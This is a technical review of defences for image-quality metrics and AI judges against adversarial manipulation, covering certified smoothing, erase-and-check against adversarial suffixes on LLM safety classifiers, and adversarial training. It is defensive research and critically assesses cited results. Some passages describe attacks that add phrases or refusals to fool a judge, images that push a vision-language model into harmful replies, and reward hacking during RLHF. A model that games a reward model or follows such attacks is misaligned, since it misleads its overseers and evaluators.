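Gushchin and colleagues tested four voting methods and two median methods. Four of the six remove the noise from each copy before the metric scores it. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the metric together are another function of the noisy copy. Two of the denoisers are diffusion models, image generators trained to turn noise into pictures. Such a model can also clean an image once, without a vote or a certificate. In the table, the score shift compares cleaned attacked images with cleaned originals. All figures are averages over seven metrics and the attacks.

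| Method (2024) | SROCC, clean | SROCC, attacked | Score shift | Certified radius | Abstentions | Certified score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 0.63 | 0.59 | 2.5% | 0.19 | 5.3% | – |
| Vote, denoised | 0.78 | 0.59 | 11.3% | 0.20 | 6.4% | – |
| Vote, one-step diffusion | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.2% | 0.19 | 10.3% | – |
| Vote, multi-step diffusion | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.0% | 0.18 | 6.8% | – |
| Median | 0.67 | 0.64 | 10.2% | – | – | 1.34% |
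| Median, denoised | 0.79 | 0.75 | 12.6% | – | – | 1.31% |

The diffusion methods look best, but these results come from only 10 images per attack. With so few, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.75 includes every correlation in the table. Denoising plausibly helps, since all four methods that use it have a higher clean correlation than the two that don't, but the order among those four could easily change with other images. The small score shifts of three of the voting methods may also be partly due to the division into classes, because an attack that raises a score within its class has no effect on the result.

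The last column of the benchmark's table gives the largest possible score change within a fixed l2 distance, as a share of the metric's range. By the benchmark's definition, smaller values are better because an attacker can change the score less, although an arrow in the table marks higher values as better. The two median methods are equally good on this measure, differing by 0.03 percentage points with spreads of 0.49 and 0.38. The table does not give the l2 distance for which the bound holds, so it is unclear whether a change of 1.3% is impressive or trivial.

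Even a small share of abstentions matters for a grader, because a contest organiser would have to decide what to do with each entry that received no certified class. With one-step diffusion, this happened to about one image in ten. Gushchin and colleagues conclude that certified methods generally give better correlations and smaller score shifts than purification, although they measured purification on far more images. They also note that the guarantees do not carry over to new data. Each certificate covers only one image, so the defender has to repeat the whole calculation for every submission.

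### How small the certified radius is

A barely visible change of 2/255 in every value of a 512 by 384 colour image has an l2 size of about 6.0, as calculated earlier. That is 32 times the certified radius of 0.19, if both use a scale on which full brightness is 1. Gushchin and colleagues define images on a scale from 0 to 255, where the same attack has a size of 1,536, and they do not specify in their table which scale the radius uses. Research on certificates typically uses the 0 to 1 scale, and assuming that scale here is also more favourable to the defence.

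On that scale, a radius of 0.19 covers an attack that changes about 2,300 of the image's values (0.4%) by one brightness step each. On the scale from 0 to 255, changing a single value by one step would exceed the radius, so the certificate would cover no change that an 8-bit image file can store.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the limits of certification, gives the general rule that an l2 radius of r protects against a change in every value only up to r/√d, where d is the number of values. For this image √d is 768, so a radius of 0.19 protects against a change of up to about one sixteenth of a brightness step in each value.

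More noise would not solve the problem. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a radius of only 3.8σ, so a radius of 6.0 would require a σ of about 1.6. The noise would then have a standard deviation larger than the whole range from black to white, and the image would be unrecognisable. The benchmark's attacks were probably well outside the certified radius in most cases. If so, the correlations on attacked images mostly reflect robustness that was observed but not certified.

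### Why noise is especially harmful to quality metrics

Unlike a classifier, which can learn to ignore added noise, a quality metric is supposed to detect it. The noise also hides the fine textures, edges and compression artefacts that a metric needs to distinguish a good image from a slightly worse one. Once every noisy copy looks bad, the scores provide little information about the original.

Shumitskaya and colleagues measured the loss at three noise levels. They tested three no-reference metrics on a fifth of KonIQ-10k, about 2,000 photographs, and three full-reference metrics on a fifth of KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted images. The pixel scale must run from 0 to 1, since noise of half a step on a 0-to-255 scale would be almost invisible. At σ = 0.1, the noise already moves a typical pixel value by about 25 of the 255 steps. The times are for one certified image with a no-reference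 metric.

| Method | SROCC, σ = 0.1 | SROCC, σ = 0.25 | SROCC, σ = 0.5 | Full-reference SROCC, σ = 0.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 4.2 s |
| Denoised median smoothing | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 7.9 s |
| DMS-IQA | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 7.9 s |
| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 6.9 s |

At σ = 0.5, plain median smoothing ranked the photographs in an order unrelated to human ratings. The two methods that use a mean had the same correlations with those ratings as the median did at every noise level, which suggests that the poor ranking comes from the noise itself and not from a few extreme scores.

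Denoising recovers much of the correlation. DMS-IQA, an earlier method from the same research group, trains the denoiser specifically for quality assessment. Its training objective combines the pixel error with the error in the predicted quality score and a term that rewards ranking images correctly. This raised the correlation for no-reference metrics from 0.63 to 0.70 at the highest noise level, but made no real difference for full-reference metrics. Any denoiser may also remove a photograph's original grain along with the added noise, in which case the metric scores a better picture than the one the viewers saw.

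### Adding the noise to the features

FS-IQA avoids damaging the image by adding noise later in the calculation. Most neural quality metrics consist of a backbone, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a scorer, which turns the features into a quality score. FS-IQA runs the backbone once on the clean image, and a small extra network then reduces the features to 512 values between 0 and 1. The method makes 2,000 copies of these values, adds Gaussian noise to each copy, scores them all and returns the median score. Developers train only the extra network and the scorer.

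The correlation stays at 0.91 even at σ = 0.5, but the table doesn't compare the methods directly. For FS-IQA, σ measures noise in the features, while for the other methods it measures noise in the pixels, so 0.5 need not mean the same in both. Shumitskaya and colleagues also trained the new scorer with noisy features, which makes it more robust to that noise, and used other images from the same collection they tested on. A fair test would compare the methods at the same certified pixel radius. The paper shows that FS-IQA preserves accuracy, but it plots the width of the bounds against the radius only for FS-IQA, so it doesn't show how much protection the method provides compared with the others.

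The certificate itself has a weak step. Median smoothing limits how much the score can change when the features change by a given amount, but an attacker changes pixels. To connect the two, FS-IQA uses the Jacobian J of the backbone and the extra network, a table of slopes that describes how quickly each feature changes with each pixel value. The largest singular value of J, written ‖J‖, is the greatest factor by which the network amplifies a tiny change to the image. The permitted pixel change is

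ε_x = σ_f / ‖J‖,

where σ_f is the noise level in the features. An attack of this size should move the features by at most σ_f, which corresponds to ε/σ = 1 in median smoothing and to bounds at the 16th and 84th percentiles.

This formula assumes the network is linear around the image, but the slope may be much steeper a short distance away. For example, the function B(x) = x + 10x² has a slope of 1 at x = 0. With σ_f = 0.5, the formula permits a change of 0.5 in x. But B(0.5) = 3, so the output changes by 3, six times the permitted 0.5. The error is worst where the slope is close to zero, because the formula then gives a very large radius. FS-IQA abstains when ‖J‖ is below 0.001, which happened for 1.5% of images, but this rule does not help when the slope is moderate at the image and steep nearby.

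A strict proof would need an upper limit on the slope everywhere within the radius. Some networks, such as the full-reference metric LipSim, are designed to have such a limit, but a developer cannot add one to an existing metric. Shumitskaya and colleagues report an experimental check of their bounds. This check can reveal large errors, but the safe radius is still an estimate, not a certificate like the one from plain median smoothing.

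They also tested FS-IQA against attacks beyond its certified radius. On 100 images, a ten-step white-box attack raised the scores of the undefended metric KonCept by up to 60%, while scores under FS-IQA fell, as expected when noise damages an image. The attack appears to have targeted KonCept without the defence. An adaptive attack would be a much harder test, and it would be easy to build because the backbone runs only once and has usable gradients.

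The strongest practical argument for FS-IQA is its speed. Without computing a certificate, FS-IQA takes 33 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.4 seconds for the denoised methods. Shumitskaya and colleagues suggest using this fast mode in real-time applications after checking the certified bounds on similar images. This check may be a reasonable way to choose between metrics, but it gives no guarantee for a particular submission, and an attacker has an incentive to submit an image unlike those checked.

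### Masking words

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent in text, because a word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. One substitute is to mask words at random. The defender makes many copies of a text, masks most of the words in each, classifies what is left and takes a vote across the results. If an attacker has replaced only a few words, many copies will show none of the replacements.

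Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, use the following condition. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the correct class and Δ the probability that at least one replaced word remains visible. The vote is safe if

p − βΔ > 0.5,

where β is the share of the affected copies that the attacker could turn away from the correct class. Setting β to 1 assumes the worst and gives a strict bound. A later version of the method approximates β by p, which gives larger radii but makes the bound depend on an estimate.

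Suppose a text has 20 words and each copy leaves two of them visible. If the attacker replaces one word, Δ is 0.10, so with β = 1 the classifier has to give the correct class for more than 60% of the copies. If the attacker replaces five words, Δ is 0.45 and the threshold rises to 95%. If each copy leaves ten words visible, replacing a single word makes Δ equal to 0.5, and no certificate is possible. The classifier therefore has to work from very little text. This can work for classifying the sentiment of a film review, where one or two words may be enough, but hardly for a judge that has to follow an argument or check a calculation.

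Zhang and colleagues reduce the damage by asking the language model to fill in the missing words before it classifies the text. When too few words remain for this to work, they delete the masks instead. They tested the method with Alpaca, an early open language model, on film reviews and news articles, using attacks that could alter up to 10% of the words. Under one of these attacks, the method raised accuracy on film reviews from 52% without a defence to 64.5%, and on news from 58.5% to 70%. Accuracy on unattacked texts changed by one percentage point, whereas plain masking reduced it by 5 points on reviews and 3 on news.

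The certificate covers only word replacements in a text of fixed length, so it offers no protection against the phrases and refusals that attackers add to an answer to fool a judge.

### Deleting words

A defender can try to delete text that an attacker has added. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, a procedure for safety classifiers that screen prompts. In its simplest form, it removes up to d tokens from the end of the text, one at a time, and runs the classifier on the full text and every shortened version. If the classifier flags any version as harmful, the procedure flags the text.

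If an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt that the classifier would flag, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original prompt, so the classifier flags it. Unlike smoothing, this argument needs no noise and no estimate of a probability, and it holds whatever the added tokens are. The procedure is therefore certain to catch at least the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches without an attack. On a standard set of harmful prompts, that share was 92% with Llama 2 as the classifier and 100% with DistilBERT, a small model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned on prompts from the same set. The guarantee would be weaker for another kind of prompt if the classifier missed more of them.

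The guarantee does not stop an attacker from making a harmless prompt look harmful, but few people would want their own request refused. The risk of false alarms matters more, because each shortened version is another chance to misclassify a safe prompt. With d = 20, the procedure still correctly classified 97% of unattacked safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. DistilBERT's training data included shortened versions of safe prompts so that it would not classify a prompt as harmful just because it was cut off.

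The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. If the attacker can add text only at the end, d = 20 requires 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere, the same d requires about 2,000 checks for a text that is 100 tokens long after the insertion. If the attacker can scatter single tokens throughout a text of that length, even d = 3 requires about 167,000. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions. One checks a random 30% of the shortened texts and detected over 90% of the attacked prompts in their tests, but it provides no certified guarantee.

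The same procedure could protect a safety classifier that judges a model's answers. It would cover a short claim of harmlessness at the end of an answer, and the version that needs more computation would also cover one at the start. Long refusals, such as those in *Know Thy Judge*, would exceed any practical d.

For a judge that gives scores, a developer could use the lowest score among all shortened versions of an answer. Adding up to d tokens could then never raise the result above the judge's score for the original text. But good answers would lose points too, since most answers are worse without their last sentence.

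### When a second model compares the answers

A vote needs a limited number of possible outcomes, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding a second model. The paper covers vision-language models, which take an image and a text and write a reply. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, pairs each copy with the same text and collects the replies. The second model then either labels each reply harmful or harmless, or groups replies that mean the same thing, and the most common label or largest group wins the vote.

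The second model makes mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues correct for them. If e is its error rate and q the lower bound on the share of replies it assigns to the winning class, the true share is at least

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

With q = 0.8 and e = 0.1, p is 0.875. When q is above 0.5 and e is below 0.5, p is at least q, so the developer can use q in place of p without knowing the error rate.

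This result requires the second model to make errors equally often in both directions, but safety judges often do not. Suppose 60% of the replies to the noisy images are harmful, and the second model labels 30% of these as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. It then calls 58% of all replies harmless. Its overall error rate is only 18%, but the procedure would certify "harmless" for a model whose replies are mostly harmful. The certificate would still correctly guarantee that a small change to the image would not alter the second model's majority label, but whether that label is right depends entirely on the second model.

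Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 as the second model. They wanted to prevent attacks that use a manipulated image to make the model comply with a harmful request. One of the requests they examined in detail received no certificate, because the model mostly gave harmful replies to noisy images of any kind, and smoothing can only stabilise a refusal that the model already tends to give.

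They found that far fewer copies are enough in practice. With 100 copies, the radius was about half of what 10,000 copies gave, and certified accuracy fell by about 15%. On four data-centre GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. A model that judges generated images could use the same method against small changes to the image. The certificate would not cover an attacker who can also change the text, for example by adding a caption for the judge to read.

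### Certified signs in training with a reward model

When a reward model guides training, the exact score of an answer matters less than whether the answer ranks above or below the alternatives. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base a certificate on this comparison. In the training method they use, the language model writes several answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores them all. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an advantage with the wrong sign moves the language model in the wrong direction.

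The certificate states how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flips. Ono and colleagues consider only changes to its last layer, which multiplies a list of features by weights to produce the score. If A is the advantage of an answer, h its features and h̄ the average features of the group, the smallest change to the weights that can flip the sign has the l2 size

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

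Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above the average. If the first answer's features are 2 away from the group average, Δ is 0.25. If the second answer's features are 10 away, Δ is only 0.05, because its unusual features make the score more sensitive to the weights. Unlike the step from features to pixels in FS-IQA, this calculation is exact because the last layer is linear.

Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the weight change the developer wants to guard against. With ε = 0.05, the first answer keeps 80% of its influence and the second loses all of it. When Δ is less than ε, the factor is negative and the update reverses direction.

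On a summarisation task with Pythia 1B, the smallest language model tested, the method raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 21% to 60%. With Qwen2.5 1.5B it made no difference (66.0% instead of 66.9%), and a competing method reached 78.3%. On general instructions, the win rates of the two models tested rose from 27% to 49% and from 42% to 51%. A stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano decided the wins, and Ono and colleagues used the same graders to choose the settings of every method, so the results do not show whether people would prefer the answers. The method did not prevent reward hacking when they relaxed the usual penalty for moving far from the original language model.

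The certificate covers changes to the reward model, whereas the graders' other certificates cover changes to the input. An answer crafted to exploit the reward model doesn't change the weights, so its certified sign may be stable but wrong. Ono and colleagues did find that Δ correlated with how often the sign stayed the same under random noise. The rank correlation was 0.72 when they added noise to all the reward model's weights and 0.67 when they added it to the numbers that represent the input words. Random noise is much milder than deliberately chosen text, so the second figure is at most a hint that Δ might help to find suspicious answers.

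### Does a certificate make a grader secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input that receives a different class, but does not show that the present class is correct. An attacked image can therefore have a certificate too. A classifier that always gave the same answer with 75% of the votes would certify every image but be useless. Similarly, an image whose score an attacker has raised from 60 to 90 might have certified bounds of 87 and 93, which show that the false score is stable.

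Cullen and colleagues also object that an attacker can choose a change that the norm measures badly, such as a rotation or a shift of the image. The recolouring attacks in the 2024 benchmark are another example. They add that certificates can help an attacker by showing which region around an image contains no successful attack, so the attacker can search elsewhere. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable information that a user can act on today.

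Cullen and colleagues also respond to two counterarguments. They accept the first, that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to lead users to neglect other precautions. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that the people who eventually rely on such systems may not be specialists, so researchers should state the limits clearly now.

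Their main objection is weaker for a score with two bounds than for a class, because median smoothing also works in reverse. If an entrant alters an honest image by an l2 distance of at most ε, the bounds calculated from the altered image contain the honest image's smoothed score. An organiser could therefore rank entries by their lower bound and be sure that no such alteration earned more than the honest image's smoothed score. Honest entrants would lose some points as well, especially for images whose noisy scores vary widely. The organiser would have to assume that every entrant stayed within ε, which nobody can check without the original image. At the radii certified so far, an entrant could exceed ε without visibly changing the image.

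## Adversarial training of image-quality metrics

In adversarial training, developers train a metric on attacked images so that small, deliberate changes no longer move its score very far. The training changes the metric's weights once, and the metric then scores images about as fast as before, without the computing time that randomized smoothing adds to every image in exchange for leaving the weights unchanged. Adversarial training provides no certificate of robustness. The main difficulty is that nobody knows what score an attacked image should get.

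### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights ω that minimise the average error between the metric's score f_ω(x) and the human rating y. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within a limit. In the 2024 benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues write this as

min_ω E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_ω(x + δ), y) ],

where δ is the change to the image, ε its largest permitted size, L the training error and E the average over all training images.

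Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it with an attack. At each training step, the program takes a batch of rated images and computes how the current metric's score responds to each pixel value. It alters the images accordingly within the limit, labels them, and adjusts the metric's weights to reduce the error. An attack crafted for earlier weights may no longer work, so the program has to craft new ones at every step.

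Long attacks slow adversarial training because a ten-step attack needs about ten extra passes through the network for every batch, so developers often train with one or two steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the error. One-step projected gradient descent (PGD-1) does the same from a random starting point, and APGD-2 takes two steps and adapts their size. Full PGD takes many small steps and is often used to test the finished metric. In *Robustness as Architecture*, an epoch of adversarial training for the metric LinearityIQA took 1.8 times as long as an ordinary one, while scoring the test images took almost the same time as before.

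*Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* examines what else has to change when the method is applied to quality metrics instead of classifiers. Chistyakova and colleagues trained LinearityIQA on KonIQ-10k, where its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.931 with ordinary training. Training only on attacked images, as is common for classifiers, lowered the correlation to 0.837, while adding clean images to each batch brought it to 0.920. They also recommend starting from a trained metric instead of training a new one, but with clean images in the batches, this raised the correlation only to 0.921.

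### The label of an attacked image

The formula compares the score of the attacked image with y, the rating viewers gave the original. If the attack leaves visible grain, training the metric to return the old rating makes it ignore grain, so it becomes worse at judging unattacked photographs with similar grain. New ratings would solve the problem, but the attacked images change at every training step, so viewers would have to rate them each time.

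Chistyakova and colleagues therefore estimated the missing labels. They tried giving every attacked image the lowest rating in the dataset, taking 5 or 10% off the original rating, and lowering the rating according to a full-reference metric. The third method is possible during training because both the original and the attacked image are available. In a simple version, if the original is rated 60 and the attacked image's similarity to it is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacked image gets a label of 57. They used several full-reference metrics, including SSIM and LPIPS, which compares the features that an image-classification network computes for the two images.

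To measure robustness, they attacked the original and the retrained metric at four strengths between 2/255 and 10/255 and plotted the average gain in score against the strength. Their integral robustness score is the area under the original metric's curve minus that under the retrained metric's. Zero means no improvement, and a higher value means attacks raise the retrained metric's score less than the original's. The table gives the integral robustness score for a ten-step PGD attack on LinearityIQA, after training with a limit of 2/255.

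| Label of attacked images | Clean SROCC, PGD-1 training | Robustness, PGD-1 training | Clean SROCC, APGD-2 training | Robustness, APGD-2 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rating | 0.917 | 0.74 | 0.858 | 0.87 |
| Lowest rating in the dataset | 0.911 | 1.80 | 0.870 | 1.53 |
| Reduced by 5% | 0.922 | 0.67 | 0.882 | 0.85 |
| Reduced by 10% | 0.923 | 0.70 | 0.901 | 0.87 |
| Reduced according to SSIM | 0.922 | 0.66 | 0.886 | 0.84 |
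| Reduced according to LPIPS | 0.921 | 0.69 | 0.906 | 0.85 |

Lowering the label mainly improves correlation on clean images, by about half a percentage point after one-step training and up to five points after two-step training, which reduces that correlation more to begin with. Apart from the lowest-rating option, the choice of label hardly affects robustness. A flat 10% reduction works about as well as SSIM here. Chistyakova and colleagues still prefer a full-reference metric because the right percentage may depend on the image and a developer would have to set it by hand.

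The lowest-rating option looks best only because the integral score keeps the sign of the change. With PGD-1 training and a one-step attack, it had an integral score of 8.2, compared with 0.75 for the original rating. Smaller score gains alone could hardly produce a value that high, so the attacked images must have received much lower scores than the clean ones. The study's R-score ignores the sign. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the largest possible score change to the actual change, so a value near zero means that attacks move the score almost as far as possible. The R-score was 0.16 for the lowest-rating option and 1.47 for the original rating. A metric trained with the lowest-rating option stops a contestant from inflating a score, but a small amount of noise could greatly lower the score of a good picture.

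An SSIM-based label is also only a prediction of how people would rate the image. SSIM matches human vision imperfectly, and any error it makes about attack noise enters the training data. Collecting human ratings for a few hundred attacked images would show how large these errors are, and would take far less work than rating every image that training produces.

### How strong the training attack should be

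For the 2024 benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues trained each of two metrics, LinearityIQA and KonCept512, in six ways, lowering the labels with either SSIM or LPIPS and limiting the two-step attack to 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. SSIM with a limit of 2/255 gave the best results. Higher limits reduced general robustness but improved the correlation on clean images. SSIM also gave a higher correlation than LPIPS on attacked images.

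The detailed figures from Chistyakova and colleagues show the same seemingly odd pattern, in which training on stronger attacks makes the metric less robust. These figures are for LinearityIQA with SSIM-based labels and the two-step attack, and the robustness column again refers to ten-step PGD.

| Limit during training | Clean SROCC | Integral robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.886 | 0.84 |
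| 4/255 | 0.918 | 0.61 |
| 8/255 | 0.921 | 0.34 |
| 10/255 | 0.917 | 0.16 |

A likely reason is that an attack of one or two steps comes close to the worst possible change within a small limit but not within a large one. With a large limit, the metric therefore trains on large, crude changes and remains vulnerable to the more carefully chosen ones that ten steps can find. Crude changes are also easier to distinguish from ordinary image content, so the network can treat them as a special case and leave its scores for clean images mostly unchanged. If this explanation is right, longer attacks during training should make larger limits useful again, but they would take much more computing time.

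Adversarial training reduced accuracy only slightly with the settings that Chistyakova and colleagues finally chose, a one-step PGD attack with a low perturbation limit and SSIM-based labels. The correlation of four no-reference metrics on clean images fell by no more than 1.8%. The loss was small partly because, after at least three epochs of retraining, they kept the weights with the best correlation on clean validation images, a choice that favours accuracy over robustness.

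The gain in robustness was modest against strong attacks. For KonCept512, the R-score under ten-step PGD rose from 0.35 to 0.59, so the typical score shift fell by less than half. Against the one-step attack, the R-score rose from 0.71 to 1.22.

Adversarial training has an advantage over defences that process the image first. An ordinary white-box attack on the trained metric is already adaptive, because the defence is in the weights and the attacker uses their gradients. Chistyakova and colleagues compared adversarial training with shrinking each image to 80% of its size, which lowers KonCept512's correlation on clean images by about as much. Under ten-step PGD, resizing had a better R-score than adversarial training when the attacker ignored the resizing (0.83 against 0.59), but a worse one when the attacker took it into account (0.25 against 0.59).

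### Attacks outside the training set

A metric trained on faint pixel noise may still be vulnerable to other changes. Chistyakova and colleagues tested LinearityIQA, trained with PGD-1, against 16 attacks on 1,000 images from a separate collection. Some attacks hide the noise in textured areas or use a full-reference metric to keep it inconspicuous. Others bend the image, recolour it or change a few pixels. Training improved resistance to every attack except AdvCF, which applies a colour filter and adds no noise. Training with SSIM-based labels gave the best resistance to 13 of the 16.

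Some of these attacks resemble the one used in training. Four are FGSM and its iterative variants, which follow the same gradient as the training attack, and several others differ from it mainly in where they place the noise. The colour and geometric attacks better test whether the protection extends to changes unlike those in training.

*Robustness as Architecture* reports less favourable results. It includes one attack that was not among the 16, a universal pattern added to every image. Adversarial training reduced the average gain from this pattern by 31% for LinearityIQA and 50% for KonCept512, but by only 10% for TReS, a metric that uses a transformer. Against stAdv, which was among the 16 and bends the image, adversarial training helped LinearityIQA but made the other two metrics a little worse. The undefended KonCept512 was already hardly vulnerable to stAdv.

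Chistyakova and colleagues also repeated one attack from 100 random starting points per image, to check that the training hadn't blocked the attack from only a few of them. The attack's gains were clearly lower after training, with a p-value reported as zero. But with 100,000 attacked images per metric, even a very small difference would be statistically significant, so the p-value doesn't show that the protection is large.

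### How far a small change can move the score

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) use a method that needs no labels for attacked images. They first estimate the largest score shift an attacker can cause by changing each pixel value by at most ε.

For a small change δ, the score moves by roughly the sum of all pixel changes, each multiplied by the slope of the score at that pixel:

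f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Σ δᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i. The attacker can choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and ε. To make the sum as large as possible, they change every value by the full ε, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every term then equals ε|gᵢ|, which gives

largest shift ≈ ε Σ |gᵢ| = ε‖∇f(x)‖₁.

The sum of the absolute slopes is the l1 norm of the gradient. Reversing every sign gives an equally large shift downwards.

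Suppose the absolute slope averages 0.005 over the 589,824 values of a 512 by 384 colour image. At that slope, taking one value from zero to full brightness would move the score by 0.005 points out of 100. The l1 norm of the slopes is about 2,950, so with ε = 2/255 the attacker can raise the score by about 23 points, although each value contributes only a tiny fraction of a point. If the signs of the changes were random instead and all slopes had the same size, their effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.03 points. A metric can therefore be stable under ordinary noise and still be easy to attack.

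Liu and colleagues present the result as a theorem, but it relies on a linear approximation and does not give a strict bound. The certified radius of FS-IQA is not a strict bound either.

### Penalising the gradient

If the largest shift is proportional to the l1 norm, training can reduce it by keeping the norm small. The obvious way is to add λ‖∇f(x)‖₁² to the usual training error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. But the training program would then have to calculate how every weight affects the slopes, which takes a second pass of differentiation and is slow for large networks. Liu and colleagues use a finite difference instead:

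‖∇f(x)‖₁ ≈ |f(x + h·d) − f(x)| / h.

Here d is +1 for every pixel value with a positive slope and −1 for every pixel value with a negative slope. The step h is small, 0.01 in most experiments. If the image in the example scores 60 and the shifted copy scores 89.5, the estimate is (89.5 − 60)/0.01 = 2,950.

The shifted copy is exactly what a one-step attack of size h would produce. The penalty therefore amounts to a form of adversarial training in which the metric's own score for the clean image replaces the human label. This avoids guessing a new rating, but training then treats any resulting change in score as an error, even when viewers would notice the difference between the images. Liu and colleagues assume that a change within the limit does not alter the human rating. To make this plausible, they kept the SSIM of most attacked images in their tests above 0.9.

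Four metrics were trained on 80% of the LIVEC photographs and tested on the rest. The table gives root-mean-square score shifts on a 100-point scale, first without the penalty and then with it. FGSM and the perceptual attack are white-box attacks; the perceptual attack takes many steps while limiting the loss in SSIM. The universal pattern and the transferred attack come from other networks.

| Metric | Clean SROCC | FGSM | Perceptual attack | Universal pattern | Transferred attack |
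|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 → 0.859 | 19.2 → 7.9 | 6.4 → 0.1 | 10.6 → 8.1 | 13.7 → 10.1 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 → 0.856 | 32.8 → 19.1 | 64.0 → 14.5 | 14.8 → 10.9 | 6.5 → 5.3 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.832 → 0.820 | 48.1 → 37.0 | 115.7 → 80.9 | 20.8 → 19.4 | 14.8 → 12.4 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 → 0.871 | 15.5 → 6.6 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 5.8 → 5.6 | 7.8 → 6.7 |

The penalty reduced the shift in 15 of the 16 cases, and usually improved rank correlation with human ratings under attack. The reductions were largest for white-box attacks, which also did the most damage without the penalty. LinearityIQA was still easy to manipulate, and a single attack step shifted its scores by 37 points. HyperIQA lost the most correlation with human ratings on clean images, where its error rose from 9.9 to 12.6 points.

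The FGSM test favours this defence because it moves the image in the direction in which the penalty flattens the metric, and its limit of 0.005 is half the step used in training. The very small shifts under the perceptual attack may also overstate the defence's robustness. A single FGSM step still moved the penalised HyperIQA by 7.9 points, while the perceptual attack, with many steps, moved it by 0.1. The perceptual attack's SSIM constraint may explain some of the difference, but its search may also have failed at these settings, which were the same for every metric, and a stronger search might succeed.

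A weak attack can easily make a metric look robust. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues ran FGSM on the undefended DBCNN with different objectives. Directly raising low scores and lowering high ones shifted scores by 32.8 points. Maximising the squared difference from the original score shifted them by only 14.6, less than the 19.1-point shift in the defended version under the stronger attack. The slope of the squared difference is zero at the clean image, so a one-step attack has no reliable direction to follow.

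The penalty's two settings, λ and the step h, both trade accuracy for stability. A higher λ reduced the shifts but lowered the clean correlation of all four metrics. For DBCNN, shortening h from 0.01 to 0.001 cut the FGSM shift from 19.1 to 7.4 points but lowered the clean correlation from 0.856 to 0.788. This loss of accuracy may be too large for a developer who needs to compare similar encoders.

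### Robustness through architecture

Training can make a network less sensitive, but its designer can also limit how much individual layers amplify a change. *Robustness as Architecture* does this with an orthogonal convolution. An ordinary convolution can stretch some changes, so a perturbation δ may leave the layer larger than it entered. An orthogonal transformation H preserves length:

‖H(x + δ) − H(x)‖ = ‖δ‖.

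The proposed block pools its input into a square, reduces the number of channels, and then applies the orthogonal convolution in the frequency domain. The researchers insert it into an existing metric, remove 10% of the weights, and fine-tune the network for five epochs without attacked images.

The block's position matters a lot. Placing the block at the start of LinearityIQA reduced the clean correlation from 0.926 to 0.766, because it disrupted the features that the following layers had learned to use. Placing it before the last group of convolutions left the correlation at 0.923 and reduced the gain from a one-step attack by 29%.

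A single orthogonal block cannot limit the sensitivity of the whole network, because the other layers can still amplify a change. If five of them each double it, they can multiply it by 32. The block only avoids adding to this amplification, so the case for it depends on the experiments. The table gives the clean rank correlation, then the area under the curve of score gains from an eight-step PGD attack (lower is better).

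| Metric | No defence | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Orthogonal block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearityIQA | 0.926 / 1.821 | 0.904 / 1.479 | 0.855 / 1.373 | 0.921 / 1.481 |
| KonCept512 | 0.915 / 1.190 | 0.794 / 0.250 | 0.815 / 0.078 | 0.884 / 0.534 |
| TReS | 0.918 / 1.086 | 0.887 / 0.748 | 0.886 / 1.085 | 0.919 / 1.084 |

*Robustness as Architecture* concludes that the block improves robustness while preserving agreement with human ratings. The figures for LinearityIQA support this. For KonCept512, both training methods stopped the attack much more effectively than the block did, but they reduced correlation far more. For TReS, the block made almost no difference to this attack and slightly increased the gain from a universal pattern. The paper notes that the design suits convolutional networks and does not yet extend to transformers.

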